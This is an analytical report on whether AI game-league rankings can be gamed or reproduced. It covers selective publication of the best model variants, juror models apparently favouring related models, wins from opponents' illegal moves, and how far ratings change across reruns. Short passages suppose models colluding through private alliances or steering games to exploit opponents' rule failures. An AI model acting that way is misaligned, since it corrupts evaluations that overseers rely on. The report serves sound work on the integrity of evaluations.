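A juror could favour a related model without planning to, or even recognising it. The models played under anonymous labels, so a juror could identify a related model only from its writing or behaviour. Models with similar training may find the same arguments convincing. They may also cooperate more easily in the private conversations earlier in the game, and a juror may then reward a former ally.

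Ability could also explain some of the pattern. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the ranking. If stronger models are better at judging who played well, OpenAI's jurors would back a deserving OpenAI finalist more often than weaker jurors do, even without favouritism. The adjustment for popularity does not rule this out, because it doesn't distinguish among a company's finalists or among jurors from other companies.

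To narrow this down, the organisers could have an unrelated model rewrite every message in a neutral style before the others read it. If the preference shrank, writing style would account for part of it. For the ranking itself, they could keep relatives off the jury, as Auto-Arena does with its committee of judges. Relatives could still favour each other in the private talks and the five elimination votes, so admitting only one model per company to each game would be safer.

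### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also gain from luck alone. A rating's standard error is the typical size of the luck in it. If a model's standard error is 20 points and the league rated it many times, each time with new games, about two-thirds of the ratings would fall within 20 points of the true one.

Now suppose that a developer enters several equally strong variants and publishes only the highest rating. On average, the published rating is

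true rating + c × standard error

where c grows with the number of variants. The values below assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.

| Variants entered | c | Average gain with a standard error of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 40 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 45 points |

Entering identical copies of a model and keeping the best rating gains the most in small tournaments, because playing four times as many games halves the standard error and therefore the gain. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models play 100 games each of a text-based strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's rating runs from 33 to 206, which implies a standard error of about 44 points. The best of ten identical copies would therefore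 gain about 68 points on average.

The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that some companies tested several unreleased models there and published only the score of the one they preferred. They found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested ten in the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

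The researchers' estimates of the benefit conflict. One passage gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Arena's figure is more plausible if luck is the only cause. A model with 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. But a model with fewer votes has a larger standard error, so luck can raise its score more. Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored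 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Their margins of error imply standard errors of about 11 points, and with errors of that size the best of 27 copies would gain about 22 points.

Arena correctly objects that the two scores are within each other's margins of error and so show no real difference. A developer who publishes the higher one therefore benefits from luck.

In practice, variants are seldom identical, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. Testing several variants can do that and still inflate the winner's rating. Suppose the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error to each score with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner's score will be about 44 points above the average variant's true strength, with half of that gap due to the winner being stronger and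 half due to luck.

New votes can help separate luck from skill. Arena announced that if a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in. If the test votes still count, some of the luck remains. For example, 60% of it would remain after 3,000 test votes and 2,000 new ones. Leaving out the test votes would remove it all. Singh and colleagues instead want every score published, including those of private models, and a limit of perhaps three variants per developer at a time.

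Some of their other findings, such as the benefit of training on the site's data, don't carry over directly to games with fixed rules, because they concern a contest in which people write the prompts and vote on the answers. The selection effect applies to both, since it requires only luck and a choice of which result to publish.

Luck is most likely to raise a team's rating in contests that allow many attempts. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition in social and strategic games, received 944 submissions from 76 teams, or about 12 each. The organisers base most of their analysis on the second stage, which removes the luck of the first if the earlier games do not count.

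TextCraft's organisers followed this principle. Before the tournament, they played 490 games to decide how much each model should reason and whether it should keep notes between turns. None of those games counted towards the ratings, so a model gained no advantage from a setting that had won by luck. The comparison was still slightly uneven, because some models had four reasoning levels to choose from and others had only two.

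Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used publicly available models in Game Arena's first three leagues, which rules out secret entries. A company could run private trials with the published software, but the official games would still be new.

### Points from illegal moves and faulty replies

A player can also win because its opponent breaks a rule or sends an answer that the software cannot read. In Game Arena's 2025 chess exhibition, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four games to o3 this way. According to Chess.com's *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, no game lasted more than eight moves, and each ended when Kimi failed four times in a row to find a legal move. The losses are strong evidence that Kimi had trouble playing legal chess, but they show hardly anything about how well o3 plays.

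The penalty depends on the game. In Game Arena's chess league, a fourth failed attempt loses the game. In poker, a second illegal action makes the player check, or fold if there is a bet to match. In Werewolf, a model whose replies remain unreadable loses only its turn. The same weakness can therefore hurt a model far more in one ranking than in another.

A player could exploit the chess rule by steering the game towards unfamiliar positions, where models make many more illegal moves, even if this weakened its own position. This would be fair if its opponent had lost track of the board, since knowing the rules is part of playing chess, but harder to defend if the opponent had chosen a good move and written it in the wrong format.

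*LLM CHESS* (2025) suggests how many points can depend on such failures. DeepSeek-R1 won 32.3% of its games against a player that moves at random, and only 62.4% of its games ended normally. The researchers then passed its suggestions, along with two from GPT-4.1 mini, to GPT-4.1, which gave the final answer. Every game then ended normally, and the win rate rose to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate from 41.9% to 78.9%. The additional models may have improved some moves, but they probably contributed little chess skill.

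But a model that makes only legal moves can still play badly. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), two small models played a new strategy game. When they gave their decisions as free text, about 98% were invalid, and the models won no games. When the software let them choose only from legal moves, they won just 10% and 2% of their games against a random player.

A league can tell the two kinds of failure apart by reporting forfeits separately from games lost on the board. It can also list the legal moves in the prompt, which Game Arena's chess harness deliberately does not do. Slow replies raise a similar problem. TextCraft ignores response time, and Game Arena allows an hour for each action in poker.

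Cancelling faulty games instead of counting them as losses would create a different loophole, because a losing player could avoid defeat by crashing. *Not Yet* (2026) shows a mild version in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide troops between battlefields. The organisers replaced invalid entries with new ones from randomly selected models. They ranked each model by the average score of its valid entries, so an invalid entry did not lower its average. There is no sign that any model took advantage of this, and models with more invalid entries tended to rank lower.

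Sometimes the rules make a game too easy for one side, as with the Seer and Doctor strategy in Werewolf. Trials by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that changing the obvious rule may not solve the problem. The villagers' win rate fell from 72.4% to 60.6% when the organisers fixed the speaking and voting order and stopped eliminating players after tied votes. When they later banned repeated protection by the Doctor and rotated the order, the rate fell by only about four more points, a drop small enough to be chance.

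Artiles and colleagues provide the best evidence that current models do not win through software faults. They had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 review all 270 games played by TextCraft's top three models, and ran automatic checks on all 900 games. They found no broken rules and no win that relied on a fault in the game's program. The top three models gave 19,925 attack orders, none of them against a target the model could not see.

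Astra had won the tournament, so it was partly reviewing its own victories, but the automatic checks do not depend on its judgment. Artiles and colleagues attribute the clean result to limits on the models, which can only send orders, cannot see the program's code, and remember nothing from earlier games. Tournaments such as CATArena lack much of this protection because they give the models the game's code and let them revise their programs between rounds.

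## Whether the rankings can be reproduced

Even if nobody tries to game a league, its ranking may change when the league is run again. Chance affects each run differently, even with the same models, and adding new models changes the set of opponents. A team that rebuilds the league from a published description will also make its own choices about the software, and may no longer have access to all the models.

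### How many games it takes to separate two models

When two models are 40 Elo points apart, the stronger should score 55.7%, which is 5.7 percentage points above half. Two equally strong models can also finish some way from 50% by luck. If no games end in draws, they stay within the following margin in 95% of series of n games:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

A model rated 40 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 55.7%, and the margin of error shrinks to 5.7 percentage points after about 290 games. For a gap of 10 Elo points, the expected score is only 51.4%, so the margin has to shrink to 1.4 points, which takes about 4,600 games. These figures are optimistic, because luck can also work against the stronger model. About half of 290-game series between models 40 points apart would still end without a clear result, and an 80% chance of a clear result takes about twice as many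 games. Draws make scores vary less by chance, so if half of the games are draws, half as many games are enough.

By this measure, Game Arena's full quota of 40 chess games is enough to distinguish two models about 110 points apart, and its quota of 200 poker matches is enough to distinguish two about 50 points apart.

Leagues can do better than this because a rating uses all of a model's games. Suppose A and B each play n games against C. The difference between their results is also evidence about the gap between A and B, but luck enters it twice, so these 2n games are worth only n/2 direct games. In a league of N models that all play each other n times, A and B share N − 2 opponents. The evidence about their gap is therefore worth

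n + (N − 2) × n/2 = nN/2 direct games

With 39 models, playing 15 games per pairing compares any two models about as precisely as 290 direct games between them would, and playing about 240 per pairing is equivalent to 4,600. These figures are the best case, in which all the models are about equally strong. A game against an opponent 400 points away provides only a third as much information as a game between equals, because its result is nearly certain. The calculation also assumes that rating gaps add up. If they don't, the model that does better against shared opponents may not be the one that wins when the two meet.

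Plomecka and colleagues simulated leagues in which the rating model holds exactly and the true strengths are known. With 40 models and 40 matches for every pair (31,200 matches in total), the final ranking had about 11 of the 780 pairs in the wrong order. When their scheduling program chose the matches and used a quarter as many, the ranking had about 18 pairs in the wrong order. The ranking from a perfectly run league would therefore change slightly from one run to the next.

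### Repeat runs

The Token Games provides the most direct evidence from real models, because Henniger and Poesia ran the whole tournament three times. They count each pair of models twice, once with each model going first, which makes 306 pairings. In 61% of these, all three duels had the same result, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided the duels and there were no draws. In 18%, each model won at least once. In the rest, some duels were draws and the same model won the others.

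Much of this stability comes from lopsided pairings. GPT-4o, which came last, got the same result all three times in 97% of its pairings, nearly always a loss. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came fifth and sixth, the figure was 44%.

The rankings from the three runs had a correlation of 0.95, and Henniger and Poesia conclude that a single run is enough to recover the ranking. With 18 models, that correlation means a model typically moves by one or two places between runs. A single run is therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two neighbours is better. When the researchers resampled all three runs, the same two models came first and second in 97% of the samples, but the same three models filled the top three places in only 61%. Smaller contests are less consistent. The runs of League of LLMs agreed on first place only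 43% of the time.

Some places in the Agent Island ranking are more certain than others. Murphy gives 95% intervals of 3.73 to 7.97 for GPT-5.5's strength and 2.07 to 4.57 for GPT-5.2's. The intervals overlap, but GPT-5.2 would be stronger only if its true strength were near the top of its range and GPT-5.5's were near the bottom. The reported figures imply a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is stronger. The probability that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex, in second and third place, are in the right order is only about 66%. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh after winning two of its five games, and its interval of 0.37 to 4.67 includes the estimates for most of the models.

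Game Arena has not rerun its ten-game league from scratch, but its organisers have analysed an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models each played 40 games against every other. After 6,120 games, the top two were 6.7 points apart, with a 95% interval of −62 to +67, so the tournament did not determine which was better. Separating them would take roughly 90 times as many games.

Plomecka and colleagues used the records of this tournament to test their scheduling program. The program requested games as it would in a live league, and they gave it the recorded results. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games each time. The program needed 1,462 games on average, and the same five models came out on top every time. But it put the official runner-up first in 77.5% of the repetitions. When they spread the same number of games evenly over all pairs, the runner-up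 came first in 47%, close to a coin flip. The choice of schedule can therefore favour one of two nearly equal models.

These repetitions are a weaker test than a real rerun, because every game in them also counts towards the full tournament's ranking. For the closest pairs, the program used all 40 recorded games. Fifteen of the 18 models also play in the current league, which shares no games with the earlier tournament. Comparing their order in the two chess rankings would be a better test of how well the result holds up in new games, although the software around the models may have changed in between.

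### New models in the field

Game Arena grew from 23 to 39 models and from 64,251 to 147,015 matches during 2026. Fifteen of the original models stayed in the league unchanged, so comparing their order before and after shows how much the new models affected it.

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings by checking every pair of models:

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs that swapped order / all pairs)

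Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if half of the pairs swapped and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Among the 15 unchanged models, only 2 of 105 pairs swapped, which gives a tau of 0.96. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, and o3 overtook Grok 4.5.

This is a limited test because the two rankings share most of their results. The organisers kept 28,573 old matches among these 15 models and added only 2,081 new ones. The new results were closer to even than the old ratings had predicted. Plomecka and colleagues point out that the scheduling program schedules more matches only when it is uncertain which model is stronger, so it tends to pick pairs whose gap the old ratings may have overstated.

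The ratings changed more than the order did. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284, and the margins of error for the two ratings do not overlap. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 shrank from 64 points to 35, which lowers its predicted score against it from 59% to 55%. Neither model's weights had changed, but GPT-5.5 faced a different set of opponents. A model's rating also depends on how the schedule divides its matches between close and distant opponents.

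To keep ratings comparable over time, the organisers shift all of them after each update so that the average of the 15 unchanged models stays at 165.5. GPT-5.5's loss of 27 points is therefore relative to that group. Three of the 15 have since left the schedule, and as more leave, the scale will depend increasingly on old matches.

### The same models in a new harness

The other eight original models kept their weights but got an upgraded harness, and all eight gained points.

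| Model | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 147 | +101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 95 | +95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 | 178 | +81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 100 | +76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144 | 201 | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 122 | +54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161 | 201 | +40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 60 | 81 | +21 |

The 15 unchanged models moved by −27 to +19 points over the same period, so changes in the field might explain Grok 4.3's gain but are unlikely to explain the larger ones. Claude Opus 4.6 climbed from 21st to 13th among the original 23.

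With these eight included, 34 of 253 pairs swapped order and tau dropped to 0.73. Of the 148 pairs that include an upgraded model, 32 swapped, compared with 2 of the other 105. A rating in Game Arena therefore describes a model together with its harness. A customer who uses Claude Opus 4.6 with different software could see a difference as large as the gap between many models in the ranking.

The upgrade also replaced much of the evidence, as the organisers dropped about 35,500 matches involving the old versions and played 34,725 new ones. This is the right way to handle a changed harness, but it makes the league's history harder to follow because a model can keep its name while its results restart from zero.

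### Close neighbours and the choice of formula

In the ranking of 39 models, only 11 of the 38 gaps between neighbours are statistically clear. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 17th and 18th place, both have a rating of 201.4. Models further apart in the ranking are much easier to distinguish, and the order is clear for about 690 of all 741 pairs. The ranking would be more accurate if it showed groups of models with shared places instead of 39 separate ranks.

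The ranking also depends partly on how the organisers combine results from the ten games. Plomecka and colleagues compared their method with six others, including averaging each model's win rate in every game, averaging its rank in every game, and counting every match equally. They also left out each game in turn. The table compares the effects of these changes with those of the newcomers and the new harness.

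| What changed | Pairs that swapped order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 16 new models joined (15 unchanged models compared) | 2 of 105 | 0.96 |
| 16 new models joined and 8 of the 23 original models got a new harness | 34 of 253 | 0.73 |
| Another way of combining the games | 20 to 31 of 741 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| One game left out | 10 to 26 of 741 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

No alternative formula moved a model by more than five places. The same four models took the top four places under every formula except one, which gives equal weight to each category of games and ranks GPT-5.5 fourth and GPT-6 Astra fifth.

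The top three models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, have no published poker results, and none of these checks can fill that gap. The published poker results end on 8 October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, fourth overall, leads the poker table. Plomecka and colleagues refitted the ranking using only the 26 models that have played all ten games, and just 5 of the 325 pairs of models changed order. That is reassuring about the rest of the field, but the refit had to leave out the top three.

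### Rebuilding a league

No second team appears to have rebuilt one of these leagues and published a comparison of the two rankings. The closest evidence comes from programming contests, where different teams have rated the same models on what was supposed to be the same scale.

Codeforces is a website where people compete to solve programming problems and receive Elo-type ratings. AI developers like to report what rating their models would have there. The first report on DeepSeek-R1 gave it 2,029, and a later one gave the same version 1,530. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, looked for choices that could produce such differences. They placed five models in the standings of past contests among human competitors. A model's rating is then the r that solves

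rank = sum over all competitors of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − competitor's rating)/400))

The right side is the number of competitors who should finish ahead of a player rated r.

Codeforces penalises wrong attempts made before a correct one, so when a model writes several solutions to a problem, the order in which they are submitted affects the result. Zheng and colleagues compared the best order (a correct solution first) with the worst (all the failures first). The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3-235B in a single contest. The typical effect is much smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1, the difference averaged 17 points with three solutions per problem and 70 with nine.

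The choice of contests mattered more. DeepSeek V3.1 was rated 2,070 in the second-hardest division's contests and 948 in the easiest division's. But the researchers used only two contests per division, so luck may explain much of the gap. When they ran the models three times on the same eight contests, MiniMax-M2's average rating ranged from 1,483 to 1,832, while Kimi K2's stayed within 29 points. In one hard contest, DeepSeek V3.1 solved a single problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points.

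The order of submissions doesn't matter in a league of models, at least if the league fits its ratings to all matches at once. The other two problems still apply. A team that rebuilds a league must choose games and opponents, much as Zheng and colleagues had to choose contests, and its models will play differently from run to run. However, the most extreme figures come from single contests, and a league with thousands of matches averages out far more of the luck.

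Chess ratings have a similar problem, because researchers use different opponents and rules. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) rates a small model that imitates grandmasters by having it play 600 games against six weakened levels of Stockfish. One illegal move loses the game, and after 90 moves by each side, Stockfish's evaluation of the position decides the winner. The paper also mentions another chess model that earned a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Game Arena's models play one another and can try again after an illegal move. Ratings from the three systems are therefore not comparable.

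In the grandmaster study, Frisoni and colleagues limit Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move instead of a fixed time, so a faster computer does not make it a stronger opponent. Anyone can download the same version years later and set the same limit. Including a few programs fixed this way in every league would give different teams common reference points. They could not replace the other opponents, since a model may do unusually well or badly against one kind of program.

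Language models are less permanent. Gemini 4 Carbon never played the six models that Game Arena retired in early October 2026, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the ranking compares it with them only through shared opponents. If a provider also withdraws a model from its service, nobody outside the company can run new matches with it. Anyone who has saved an open model's weights can still run it.

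Small decisions in the software can also be hard to copy. In Game Arena's two team games, the scheduler counted each match as four results, one for every pairing of players from opposite teams. This overstated the evidence from each match, so the scheduler stopped some pairings too early. In simulations of the word-clue game, 1.68% of the pairs treated as settled were in the wrong order, compared with 0.26% when each match counted once. The final ratings count each match once, so researchers working only from the rating formula would probably write a different scheduler and get different matches. The organisers also ran their scheduler without a fixed random seed, although the software allows one, so even the original program would not produce the same schedule again.

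Murphy published the logs of all 999 Agent Island games and the code for analysing them, so other researchers can recalculate every rating, check the finding about votes for related models, or try a different statistical model. However, Murphy held back the software that runs the games, planning to release it after peer review. Until then, nobody else can play new games under exactly the same conditions. Recalculating the ratings from the old logs would reproduce any result that was due to luck.

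Cost is a serious obstacle only for some leagues. Poker accounted for $1.04 million of Game Arena's model fees, but the four cheapest games (the word-clue game, Dark Hex, bargaining and Coin Game) cost about $58,000 in total. One full run of the Token Games costs about $780.
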